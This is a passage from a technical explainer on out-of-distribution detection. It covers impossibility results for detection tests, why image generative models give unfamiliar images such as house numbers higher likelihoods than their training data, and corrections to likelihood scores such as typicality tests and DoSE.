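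Q has a mirror image, Q′, which produces only pairs with opposite signs. An equal mixture of Q and Q′ is exactly P, so the average of any single-sample test's power against Q and Q′ equals its false-alarm rate. For example, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 10% power against Q has zero power against Q′.

With ten pairs from the same source, this trade-off disappears. Ten pairs from P all have matching signs with probability 1/1024, while ten pairs from Q always do. A batch test can reject whenever all ten pairs have matching signs or all ten have opposite signs. Its false-alarm rate is 1/512, and it catches both Q and Q′ every time.

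However, this works only because the test uses the signs. For any number of independent pairs, the values of −log p(x) have the same joint distribution whether the pairs come from Q or P, so neither their average nor any other summary of them can distinguish the two sources. This failure is more complete than in the earlier examples, where the two sources had only the same average likelihood.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a source R, made by moving each pair from P onto the diagonal x₁ = x₂ without changing its distance from (0, 0). P produces two equal numbers with probability zero, so a test for equality would catch R from a single input with no false alarms, even though the likelihood still does no better than chance. A poor result from one score therefore does not mean that two sources are hard to tell apart.

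### Limits on batch tests

Statisticians had found related limits on batch tests decades earlier. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, considered departures from P in many orthogonal directions, which roughly means that each changes the distribution in a way unrelated to the others. For a normal distribution, shifting the mean and changing the spread are two such directions, and adding ever finer ripples to the density gives more.

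Suppose each departure is just large enough for a test designed for it alone to have 64% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. Janssen's bound then implies that no single test with that false-alarm rate can reach 50% power in more than 12 of these directions. A larger sample makes any fixed departure easier to detect, but the same limit then applies to smaller departures. Janssen concludes that choosing a test means choosing which alternatives to favour, and advises statisticians to find out which ones the tests in their software favour.

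Barron (1989), in *Uniformly Powerful Goodness of Fit Tests*, divided the space of inputs into cells and considered every distribution whose cell probabilities differ from P's by at least a fixed total. Some tests have error rates that shrink exponentially against all these distributions at once if the number of cells that matter under P grows in proportion to the sample size, but no test does if that number grows faster. Pooling inputs can therefore reveal coarse differences of any shape, but detecting arbitrarily fine ones takes more data or some idea of where the differences lie.

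### When P and Q overlap

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. According to Proposition 2 of Zhang and colleagues, if Q sometimes produces inputs in the support of P, every test has a non-zero probability of error.

Their condition is slightly too weak. Their own source R lies entirely within the support of P, but one input is enough to detect it, because P gives the diagonal a total probability of zero. The conclusion holds only if the overlap has positive probability under both distributions.

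Even then, the proposition rules out only a test that never errs. Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 and 20 overlap everywhere, but a threshold halfway between them misclassifies only about one in 10²³ inputs. The total variation distance, discussed above, determines how much error is unavoidable.

When P and Q overlap, a wrong model of P can detect inputs from a given Q better than the true model can. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test between two known distributions ranks inputs by the ratio p(x)/q(x). Zhang and colleagues point out that a model whose density is proportional to this ratio, where such a density exists, will produce the best possible ranking even though it is wrong about P.

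For example, let P be the standard normal and let Q be a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is then proportional to the density of a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 4/3. This model describes P less well than the standard normal does, but its centre is further from Q. As a result, −2 counts as less suspicious than +2, which makes sense because Q produces +2 far more often. The model's AUROC is 0.91, compared with 0.89 for the true density of P.

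Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the same effect with images. For P, they used the distribution of images generated by a Glow flow trained on CIFAR-10, so that they knew its density exactly. They then trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 images from P, stopping early to make its errors obvious. The small model averaged 3.67 bits per dimension on new images from P, compared with 3.45 for the true model (lower is better). Yet it was better at distinguishing CelebA faces, used as Q, from P, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96 for the true model. Its errors lowered the likelihood of both sets of images, but lowered it more for the faces.

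This difference is small and comes from a single pair of sources, but it shows that a better fit to P does not guarantee better detection. It could not have happened if P and Q shared no inputs, because the true density of P would then separate them perfectly. Zhang and colleagues believe that many real image collections do not overlap, and this is part of their case against the typical-set explanation.

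### Learning from examples of P

So far we have assumed that P is known exactly. A real detector has to learn P from examples, and researchers have studied whether more examples can make up for never seeing Q. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) call detection learnable if some training procedure approaches the lowest error rate available to it as the number of examples from P grows. A single guarantee on how fast it does so must hold for every pair of P and Q under consideration.

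Write α for the share of foreign inputs, as before. A rule's overall error rate is

(1 − α) × false-alarm rate + α × miss rate

Training data from P, however plentiful, contain no information about α or Q, so the learner has to choose one rule for every possible α and Q. In the quadrant example, accepting everything is best when α is below 1/3 and gives an error rate of α. Above 1/3, it is better to reject all pairs with matching signs, which gives an error rate of (1 − α)/2. A learner that accepts everything therefore misclassifies half of all inputs when α is 1/2, twice the lowest possible rate. Rejecting matching signs also misclassifies half of all inputs when none are foreign.

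Fang and colleagues used this kind of conflict to derive a necessary condition for learning detection. The lowest error rate on the mixture must equal the weighted sum of the lowest error rates on P and Q separately. If the learner can choose to accept everything or reject everything, that sum is zero, because the first rule has no false alarms and the second has no misses. Any real overlap between P and Q makes the lowest error rate on the mixture positive, so the condition fails. They conclude that no procedure can learn detection for all pairs of distributions, except in the trivial case where the available rules never disagree about what to reject.

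Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved a similar impossibility for AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on α. Q and Q′ again show why. Any score's AUROC against Q and its AUROC against Q′ add up to 1, so a score that reaches 0.75 against one gets 0.25 against the other.

Even when familiar and unfamiliar sources have no possible inputs in common, Fang and colleagues found that detectors built from standard fully connected neural networks can be guaranteed to work for every such pair of sources only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

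Digital images meet that requirement, but this helps little in practice. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Because that number is finite, a detector could memorize its training set and reject everything else. It would never accept a foreign image, and its false-alarm rate would tend to zero as the training set grew to include nearly everything P can produce. But a new photograph almost never matches an old one exactly, so with any realistic training set this detector would reject practically every ordinary photograph.

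Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that no learning rule, whether or not it uses a neural network, can get its expected error rate below α(1 − α) for every pair P and Q with separate supports. If 10% of inputs are foreign, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error rate from accepting every input. The training examples always leave gaps, and the learner cannot know whether P or Q fills them. Accepting inputs that fall in the gaps risks missing foreign ones, while rejecting them risks false alarms.

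### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Garov and Chaudhuri then looked for additional assumptions that make detection learnable. They distinguish two kinds of guarantee. A uniform guarantee fixes in advance how many training examples are enough for every pair of distributions. A non-uniform guarantee lets the number depend on P, but the learner must still be able to tell when it has enough.

| Assumption about P and Q | Non-uniform guarantee | Uniform guarantee |
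|---|---|---|
| Separate supports | No | No |
| Supports separated by more than a known distance | Yes | Only with a further limit, such as a known bound on the size of P's support |
| Separate supports, and the density of P or Q changes no faster than a known rate | Yes | Only with a further limit, such as a known bound on the size of P's support |
| Separate supports, and P's support is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
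| Separate supports, P's support is convex, and P has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The second row has the simplest method, which accepts an input if it is within a distance τ of a training example and rejects it otherwise. If every foreign input lies more than τ from everything that P can produce, it also lies more than τ from every training example, so the detector never accepts one. False alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the support of P. Fang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for detectors that compare an input with its nearest training examples.

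The number of training examples required can be enormous. Suppose that P is spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, that τ is 0.1, and that distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate. Each example then covers a cube with sides of length 0.2, so covering the whole space takes at least 5 examples in one dimension, nearly 10 million in ten dimensions, and 5³⁰⁷² for a small colour image. Real photographs occupy only a tiny part of that space, so they should need far fewer, but nobody knows how many or what τ should be. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the separation may hold in the internal representation of a suitably trained network, which usually has fewer dimensions.

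A limit on how fast the density changes works in a similar way. If Q has zero density at a training example and its density can only rise slowly, Q has little probability near that example, so the detector can safely accept a small region around it. If P's density changes slowly instead, the detector can estimate that density and accept the regions where it is high enough. This second method resembles an ordinary likelihood test. Sources that overlap P would defeat it, but it works here because P and Q have separate supports.

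A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If P's support is convex, a detector can accept everything that lies between its training examples and reject the rest. This fails in a case given by Garov and Chaudhuri, where 99% of P's probability lies on the edge of a disc and 1% inside it. A polygon drawn through any number of training examples will contain almost none of the edge, so at least 99% of ordinary inputs trigger false alarms. Requiring P to have a density rules out such cases. Photographs seem unlikely to have convex support, though, since the point halfway between two of them is a double exposure.

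These assumptions concern the unknown Q as well as P, so data from P cannot confirm them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even the assumption that P and Q have separate supports cannot be tested. For similar collections such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Fang and colleagues suspect an overlap and do not settle when detection is possible.

### Are real sources this awkward?

A natural objection is that nobody selects real out-distributions to defeat a particular score. The Q in Proposition 1 is artificial, and there is no reason to expect house numbers to resemble it. Garov and Chaudhuri use a version of this argument to explain why detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks despite the pessimistic theory. They suggest that the benchmark data may have convenient properties, such as a wide separation between the sources, and that little can be inferred about an average case from a worst-case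 theorem.

The objection is right that an impossibility theorem does not predict failure on any particular dataset, but a score can still fail on a source that nobody designed to defeat it. In the experiments described earlier, pictures of letters had almost the same distribution of likelihoods as pictures of clothing under a PixelCNN. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a later version of that model, on clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, where its AUROC was 0.097, far worse than the 0.5 in the proposition.

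A detector can also miss a large change because it monitors too many attributes. *No Free Lunch*, a 2023 paper on anomaly detection, argues that adding attributes to a representation makes an anomaly in any one of them harder to detect. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) gives the example of bird photographs, which vary in species, pose and background. It cites a result for a simplified Gaussian setting, in which the difference between power and false-alarm rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of attributes d grows.

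In a simple version, each attribute is an independent standard normal under P, the score is the sum of their squares, and the foreign source shifts one attribute by three standard deviations. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test catches 85% of foreign inputs if it monitors only that attribute. With ten attributes it catches just under half, and with a hundred about 16%, because ordinary variation in the other attributes hides the shift. Monitoring fewer attributes would help only if the operator knew which ones to keep. *No Free Lunch* therefore concludes that detection has to rely on a prior assumption about the anomalies.

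The most direct assumption is that we can list the sources that matter. If there is only one, Q, and its distribution is known, the ratio p(x)/q(x) gives the best possible test. Examples from Q can serve a similar purpose. Zhang and colleagues retrained PixelCNN++ to assign high likelihood to clothing and low likelihood to digits, and the AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000. The average log-likelihood of the clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562, so the model lost little of its fit to P. But the model saw digits in training, so this result does not show how it would handle other unfamiliar images.

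The list also has to be short enough, or its members similar enough, for one test to detect them all. Listing both Q and Q′ in the quadrant example would not help, because any single-sample test that gains power against one loses the same amount against the other.

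## Why can a model give unfamiliar inputs a higher likelihood than its own training data?

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that generative models often give unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than images like those they were trained on. Training should have the opposite effect, because it raises the likelihood of the training images and the total probability is fixed, which should leave less for other kinds of images. They trained a Glow flow on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 and measured its likelihoods in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits, while house numbers from SVHN averaged 2.39. Over 3,072 dimensions, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so by this average the model's density at a house number was about 10⁹⁹⁴ times its density at a new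 CIFAR-10 image.

Other models and datasets gave similar results. A flow trained on clothing averaged 2.96 bits on new clothing and 1.83 on handwritten digits, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. One trained on CelebA gave house numbers higher likelihoods than faces. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder showed the same effect. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows made almost no difference. Stopping the training early would not have helped, because the house numbers had higher likelihoods throughout. However, a flow trained on SVHN did not show the reverse effect of giving CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods than house numbers.

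Newer models have the same problem. In 2026, Bomatter and colleagues trained a flow-matching model, the continuous kind of flow described earlier, on CIFAR-10. When they used low likelihood to flag unfamiliar images, the AUROC for SVHN was 0.105, far below chance. When they trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, it was 0.980. Flagging high likelihoods instead would fix the first case but reduce the AUROC in the second to 0.020.

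Models trained on CIFAR-10 also never seem to generate house numbers, so an explanation has to show how an image can have a high likelihood under a model but almost no chance of being sampled from it.

### High density, little probability

A flow's likelihood is a density, which is probability per unit of volume. A region with high density can still contain almost no probability if its volume is small enough.

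In the earlier example, a flow makes a small colour image from a list of 3,072 standard normal numbers. At a distance r from the centre, where all the numbers are zero, the log-density is a constant minus r²/2. The sum of squares r² averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of only 78, so nearly all draws lie close to r = √3072, or 55.4. The log-density there is 3072/2 = 1,536 nats below its peak (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). Nobody will ever see a draw near the centre, even though the density there is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher than at a typical draw.

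The volume of a thin shell at distance r grows in proportion to r³⁰⁷¹. Moving inwards from 55.4 to half that distance multiplies the density by e¹¹⁵² but divides the volume by 2³⁰⁷¹, or about e²¹²⁹, so the probability falls by a factor of roughly e⁹⁷⁷.

The typical-set hypothesis, from the 2019 paper on typicality by Nalisnick and colleagues, is that SVHN images lie in a region where the model's density is high but from which it rarely generates samples. They pointed out that an all-black image had the highest density of any input they had tried on a model of clothing images, although the model never generated one. If they are right, the model may be perfectly accurate, because ordinary images need not have the highest densities.

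Wang, Dai and colleagues offer some support for this in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They fitted a multivariate normal distribution to CIFAR-10, and it almost always gave SVHN images a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images (an AUROC of 0.02 for detecting SVHN by its low likelihood). So the reversal can occur without a deep network. But a normal distribution is a poor model of photographs, so we can't infer from this result what a perfect model would do.

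The theory also has a gap, because the theorem about typical sets concerns long sequences of independent draws and here there is only one image. Nalisnick and colleagues instead treat the 3,072 numbers within the image as the sequence. This works if the likelihood factorizes over dimensions, meaning that p(x) = p(x₁) p(x₂) … p(x₃₀₇₂), because log p(x) is then a sum of 3,072 independent terms and its average per dimension will be close to the expected value. The likelihood factorizes this way for Gaussian noise but not for photographs, because neighbouring pixels depend on one another. Wang and colleagues know of comparable guarantees only for certain other families of distributions, none of which describes a general collection of images.

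Without such a guarantee, a single input can be ordinary and still lie far from the typical set. Suppose that half of all inputs are lists of 3,072 standard normal numbers, and the other half are lists of the same length drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The first kind has a negative log-density of about 4,360 nats and the second about −2,710 (the value can be negative because a density can exceed 1). The entropy is the average of the two, about 820 nats, and almost no input has a negative log-density close to that. Both kinds of ordinary input would therefore get extremely suspicious typicality scores, while the best score would go to an input that this source almost never produces.

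CIFAR-10 is less extreme, but its likelihoods also vary widely. When Bomatter and colleagues compared it with SVHN, CIFAR-10 images had both the highest and the lowest likelihoods.

### A very small error

Zhang and colleagues reject the premise of the typical-set hypothesis. They believe that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports. If so, the true CIFAR-10 density is zero at any SVHN image of a house number, and any positive density the model assigns there is an error.

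They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. When a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed 100 times, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, but the typical set leaves it out, as with the earlier coin. Replacing one particular sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails in the set with the all-heads sequence keeps the set the same size and makes it slightly more probable, because 100 heads is 3²⁵ times, or about 850 billion times, as probable as the sequence it replaces. If a set qualifies by being small and highly probable, the new set qualifies better, even though it excludes an ordinary sequence.

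Most people would still find 100 heads suspicious, with good reason, because a two-headed coin would produce them every time. But this reason assumes a particular Q, and the typical set depends only on P.

Zhang and colleagues then show how small an error could cause the reversal. Let P spread its probability evenly over a million possible images, and let Q produce only ten thousand others. The true probability of each image from P is 10⁻⁶. Suppose that a model wrongly moves 1% of the total probability from the first group to the second:

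- Each image from P now has probability 0.99 × 10⁻⁶.
- Each image from Q has probability 0.01/10,000 = 10⁻⁶.

Every foreign image is now more likely than every ordinary one, so the AUROC of the likelihood is 0. Yet 99% of the model's samples are still ordinary images, and the average negative log-likelihood of ordinary images rises only from 13.816 to 13.826 nats. If Q produces only a hundred images, moving 0.01% of the probability to them is enough to produce the same AUROC.

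The figures for Glow allow a rough estimate for real images. When trained on SVHN, Glow averaged 2.06 bits per dimension on new house numbers, or about 6,319 bits per image. House numbers therefore behave roughly like a set of at most 2⁶³¹⁹ equally likely images. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 used about 7,339 bits per house number, which corresponds to a probability of 2⁻⁷³³⁹ for each image. The whole set therefore receives about 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ of that model's probability, or 10⁻³⁰⁷. This estimate treats every house number as average, and those with unusually high likelihoods would raise the total. Still, it shows that the model can give house numbers high likelihoods yet have no realistic chance of generating one.

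It also shows why training might leave such an error in place. Maximum-likelihood training heavily penalizes a model for giving a training image almost no probability, but it penalizes probability placed elsewhere only to the extent that this leaves less for the training images. Returning 10⁻³⁰⁷ of the probability to animals and vehicles would improve their average log-likelihood by about 10⁻³⁰⁷ nats.

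Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that poor fit cannot be the cause. A flow they trained on clothing gave digits higher likelihoods than images it had generated itself, and for those images the model's density is correct by definition. This rules out the explanation that the model fits new clothing badly. But the same result occurs in Zhang and colleagues' example, where 99% of the model's own samples have a lower likelihood than any image from Q, so a small amount of misplaced probability could still be the cause.

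### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect density does not define what counts as an outlier. Changing the coordinates that describe the inputs changes volumes, and therefore densities. For example, we can describe a sample of 3,072 Gaussian noise values by its direction and its distance r from the centre. This multiplies the density by a factor proportional to r³⁰⁷¹. The density was highest at the centre, but it is now zero there and highest near r = 55.4, even though the samples are the same.

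With unlimited data, Le Lan and Dinh say, a detector should give the same verdict in any coordinates that preserve all the information. They prove that density cannot meet this requirement. Let p be a density that is positive everywhere, and let s be any continuous score that stays above some positive number. Keep all the coordinates of x except the last, x_D, and replace that one with

y = ∫₀^{x_D} p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt

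This change stretches the space around x by a factor of p(x)/s(x). Dividing the old density, p(x), by that factor gives a new density of s(x).

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so that small values are rare. Choosing s(x) = 1/x gives the new coordinate y = 2x³/3. The density at x = 0.1 rises from 0.2 to 10, while the density at x = 0.9 falls from 1.8 to 1.1, so the ranking reverses. Choosing s(x) = 1 gives every input the same density, so the typicality score can't distinguish between inputs either.

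Le Lan and Dinh show that in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of an ordinary input and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. They first map the distribution to a uniform one, where moving points without changing volumes doesn't affect the density. They then rotate a small region so that the two points change places, with the rotation fading out towards the region's edge, and map everything back. Knowing that a flow's noise is standard normal is therefore not enough to tell which inputs are outliers.

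They also give an example with ordinary colour values. In an image of 15,625 pixels, almost all are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one or two are a particular dark grey. A viewer would pick out the white pixels. But the black pixels, though about a thousand times as numerous, are spread over a thousand times as much colour space, so black and white have the same density. Both the likelihood and the typicality score flag only the dark grey pixels.

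Zhang and colleagues reply that a change of coordinates cannot give positive density to an input outside the support of the true distribution P. If house numbers have zero density under P, no such change can rank them above ordinary images. Le Lan and Dinh accept that one could assume CIFAR-10 and SVHN are disjoint, but they advise scepticism. Adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes their densities positive everywhere, and in general nobody knows whether anomalies lie outside the support.

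Adding a tiny amount of noise makes the supports overlap, which restores the conditions of the theorem. But the noise argument is weaker than it looks, because the noise barely changes how well the best test can separate the two sources, and reversing the density ranking might require a change of coordinates that stretches the space enormously. The theorem shows that density guarantees nothing without a reason to trust the coordinates, but pixel values could still be a good choice.

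Coordinates cannot explain every case. PixelCNN also gives house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, but it assigns probabilities to discrete images, and recoding these without loss leaves their probabilities unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction does not directly apply to discrete images, although the choice of which images to treat as identical is still arbitrary.

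### Smooth images score well

None of these accounts explains why the model gives a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers but not to pictures of static, for example. The likelihood seems to depend much more on texture than on what an image shows.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels and transformations that suit images in general, not just those in the training set. If a model has learned mainly that pixels resemble their neighbours, it will assign a high likelihood to any smooth image. A house number on a plain background is easier to predict from neighbouring pixels than a photograph of a frog among leaves.

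Changing the network can reduce the problem. Kirichenko and her co-authors improved detection by altering the flow's layers. Zhang and colleagues cite another experiment that replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which process local patches, with fully connected ones. This improved detection on difficult pairs, although the likelihoods got worse.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, linked high likelihood to simplicity. In one experiment, described in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they started with random noise and repeatedly averaged neighbouring pixels, enlarging the result back to the original size each time. This makes the image progressively simpler without making it resemble the training data.

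Nalisnick and colleagues had already found that plain, single-colour images received the highest likelihood of all under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.59 bits per dimension. Making images greyer, which moved their pixel values towards the middle of the range, raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They suggested that SVHN scores higher because it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that its pixel values have a similar mean but vary less. If the log-density curves downward around the mean, as in a normal distribution, images that stay closer to the mean will score higher on average.

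"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" examines a simplified Glow that stretches space by the same factor for every image. A rough quadratic approximation predicted that the model would give SVHN's house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images whatever parameters the training produced, and in the experiment it did. The problem therefore occurs even when the stretching factor doesn't vary between images. In the ordinary Glow, that factor was what raised the likelihood of house numbers, since their density in the noise space was slightly lower than that of CIFAR-10 images.

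The clearest evidence comes from altered copies of the same photographs, because their content stays the same. Bomatter and colleagues tested whether low likelihood under their CIFAR-10 model could detect altered CIFAR-10 images:

| Alteration | AUROC of low likelihood |
|---|---|
| Reduced contrast | 0.19 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.20 |
| Defocus blur | 0.26 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 |

Blurring a photograph usually raised its likelihood above that of untouched photographs, while adding noise lowered it. The reverse experiment changes the content but keeps the texture similar. Wang and colleagues took CIFAR-100, which comes from the same large collection of photographs as CIFAR-10, and removed the classes that overlap with CIFAR-10. The likelihoods from four models separated the remaining images from CIFAR-10 with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.59, close to chance. The reversal disappeared when the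 textures were similar, but likelihood was still almost useless for detecting the unfamiliar objects.

These results explain which images get higher likelihoods, but not whether those likelihoods are errors, since a perfectly accurate model might also give smooth images high densities.

### Entropy and dimension

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, show how a perfect model could fail in this way. When inputs come from Q, their average negative log-likelihood under a model M is

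average of −log m(x) = KL(Q ‖ M) + H(Q)

H(Q) is the entropy of Q. KL(Q ‖ M) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if M matches Q and grows as M becomes a worse description of Q. This mismatch lowers the average likelihood of inputs from a foreign source, but if the source's entropy is low enough, that average can still be higher than the average for ordinary inputs.

This happened in the earlier example, where the standard normal distribution averaged 1.42 under a perfect model and the narrow source averaged about 0.92. The narrow source's average is the sum of a mismatch of 1.81 and an entropy of −0.88.

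In one dimension, individual draws still overlap a great deal. With 3,072 independent numbers of each kind, the average difference grows to about 1,520 nats, while its standard deviation is only 39. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem apply Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, to such figures. Here it guarantees that a random foreign input has a higher likelihood than a random ordinary one at least 99.9% of the time.

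House numbers probably have a lower entropy than CIFAR-10 photographs. The SVHN model's 2.06 bits per dimension is an upper limit on the entropy of house numbers, apart from sampling error. The CIFAR-10 model needed 2.39 bits for house numbers, so its mismatch with SVHN is at least 0.33 bits per dimension. The mismatch would have to be at least 1.4 bits to bring house numbers down to the average likelihood of ordinary images.

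However, the formula holds for every model, good or bad, so we can't use it to identify the cause. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that poor fit may be part of the problem. They note that if P and Q had disjoint supports, a perfect model's mismatch with Q would be infinite and it would give the foreign images zero likelihood, which real models don't do. Work on the entropy account continues, for example in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026).

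Kamkari and colleagues instead describe simplicity in terms of dimension. Images lie on a curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values. An image's local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move from it without leaving that surface. A plain image of a digit probably has fewer such directions than a textured photograph.

Their illustration uses two clusters in three-dimensional space. One is a flat sheet, with a standard deviation of σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The other is a thin rod, with a standard deviation of σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The rod has probability δ and the sheet has the rest. With σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, the density at the centre of the rod is about ten times that at the centre of the sheet, yet only one sample in a thousand comes from the rod. Making the rod thinner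 raises its density further but leaves its total probability unchanged.

This also explains why the reversal goes only one way. If the foreign images had a higher dimension than the training images, they would fill more volume, so a model that gave them high densities would also give them a lot of probability and would generate them. In a test with a flow trained on images of clothing, images of digits had higher likelihoods than clothing but lower estimated dimensions, as the theory predicts.

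Kamkari and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that CIFAR-10 and SVHN probably do not overlap. If so, geometry explains how a model can be badly wrong about SVHN's house numbers while remaining accurate almost everywhere else. The findings of Kirichenko and colleagues explain why the error tends to fall on house numbers. These accounts seem to me compatible, and more convincing together than any one alone.

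### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The main disagreement is whether a perfect model of P would also give house numbers high likelihoods. Better models have not settled it. The likelihoods of a flow and a diffusion model tested by Kamkari and colleagues had AUROCs of 0.063 and 0.064 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and the 2026 flow-matching model reached only 0.105. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high likelihoods to model error, which should shrink as models improve. These results count against them only if the error is large, because a model can improve greatly on ordinary images without correcting an error that involves a minute share of the probability.

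Two models can fit the training data almost equally well and still give unfamiliar inputs very different likelihoods. When Zhang and colleagues retrained PixelCNN++ to give images of digits low likelihoods, its fit to the training images of clothing hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and treating it as the true distribution, which let them approximate the true likelihood of any image. They drew 80,000 images from it to train two other models. They made outliers by zeroing half of the autoencoder's latent code, the list of numbers from which it makes an image. These outliers had higher likelihoods than ordinary images under the true distribution, for much the same reason as the centre of the Gaussian does.

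One trained model was a PixelCNN++ and the other was an energy-based model. Energy-based models had attracted attention because they sometimes give house numbers lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. Both models correctly gave the outliers higher likelihoods, but the energy-based model separated them from ordinary images much less clearly than the true distribution did. A model that gives unfamiliar images low likelihoods is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

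This shows that the reversal can occur without any error. It doesn't show that this happens with photographs, because the artificial source could itself produce the outliers. For real photographs, it may depend on whether the total probability of house numbers under P is zero or about 10⁻³⁰⁷. If it is zero, a perfect model will reject all of them, but if it is 10⁻³⁰⁷, a perfect model could still give each house number a higher likelihood than most CIFAR-10 images, even though the total variation distance between the two sources would be practically 1. No collection of photographs will be large enough to tell these two cases apart.

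## How have likelihood scores been corrected for single inputs?

Researchers have proposed many corrections to a generative model's likelihood to avoid its worst errors. Most target the same failure, in which a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers higher likelihoods than new images of animals and vehicles. In every formula below, a higher score means the input is more suspicious, which reverses the sign used in some of the original papers.

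### Unusual likelihoods in either direction

If foreign images can have likelihoods that are too high, an obvious remedy is to reject both extremes. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues does this when the batch contains a single input:

score(x) = | −log p(x) − H |

As before, H is the average of −log p(x) over the training images. The test needs only the trained model and some held-out ordinary images to set the threshold. It assumes that foreign inputs have likelihoods far from the average.

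For an exact example, let P produce lists of 3,072 independent standard normal values, and suppose the model is perfect. The negative log-likelihood of such lists averages 4,359 nats, with a standard deviation of 39. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a one-sided test rejects values above about 4,423, while the typicality test rejects anything more than 77 from the average. Now take two inputs that P would practically never produce:

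- A list in which every value is 0.5 has a negative log-likelihood of 3,207. It passes the one-sided test easily, but its typicality score is 1,152, so the typicality test rejects it.
- A list in which every value is 1 has a negative log-likelihood of 4,359, exactly the average. Its typicality score is zero, the lowest possible, so it passes both tests.

Photographs show the same pattern. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10. The training images averaged 2.20 bits per dimension, house numbers 1.19 and CIFAR-100 images 2.27. Replacing the likelihood with its distance from the training average raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.08 to 0.83, but the AUROC for CIFAR-100 stayed close to chance, at 0.54, and the AUROC for CelebA faces fell from 0.62 to 0.41. Such a fall can happen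 when the foreign images' likelihoods overlap those of ordinary images but vary less, so that more of them lie near the average.

A good result for house numbers doesn't show that the typical-set hypothesis is right. Zhang and colleagues point out that a score that rejects unusually high likelihoods will work just as well if those likelihoods are errors.

### How common are the input's statistics?

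Distance from the average likelihood is a poor test when ordinary inputs come in several kinds. In the earlier mixture of two kinds of noise, inputs that almost never occur got the best typicality score. In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring how often a value occurs instead. Applied to the likelihood alone, their method would accept both kinds of noise and reject the rare inputs in between.

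The full method, DoSE, uses several statistics. For a flow, these are the log-likelihood, the log-density of the noise list u, and the logarithm of the factor by which the flow stretches space. It works as follows:

1. Compute the three statistics s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the training images.
2. Fit a smooth density curve, f₁, f₂ or f₃, to the values of each statistic.
3. Compute the same statistics for the test input and look up how common each value is.

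score(x) = −log f₁(s₁(x)) − log f₂(s₂(x)) − log f₃(s₃(x))

DoSE needs no labels or foreign images, and it works with any already trained model. It assumes that a foreign input has a rare value for at least one statistic.

Adding the three terms can hide an unusual combination of common values. For example, if two statistics are normally both high or both low, an input with one high and one low may still get an ordinary score. In a flow, the log-likelihood is the difference between the other two statistics, so including it reveals some of these combinations. Another version of DoSE uses a one-class support vector machine, which considers the statistics together and draws a boundary around the training images' values.

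Kamkari and colleagues add a statistic chosen to match their geometric explanation of the reversal, so that the detector checks dimension as well as density. Their method accepts an input only if

log p(x) ≥ a and LID(x) ≥ b

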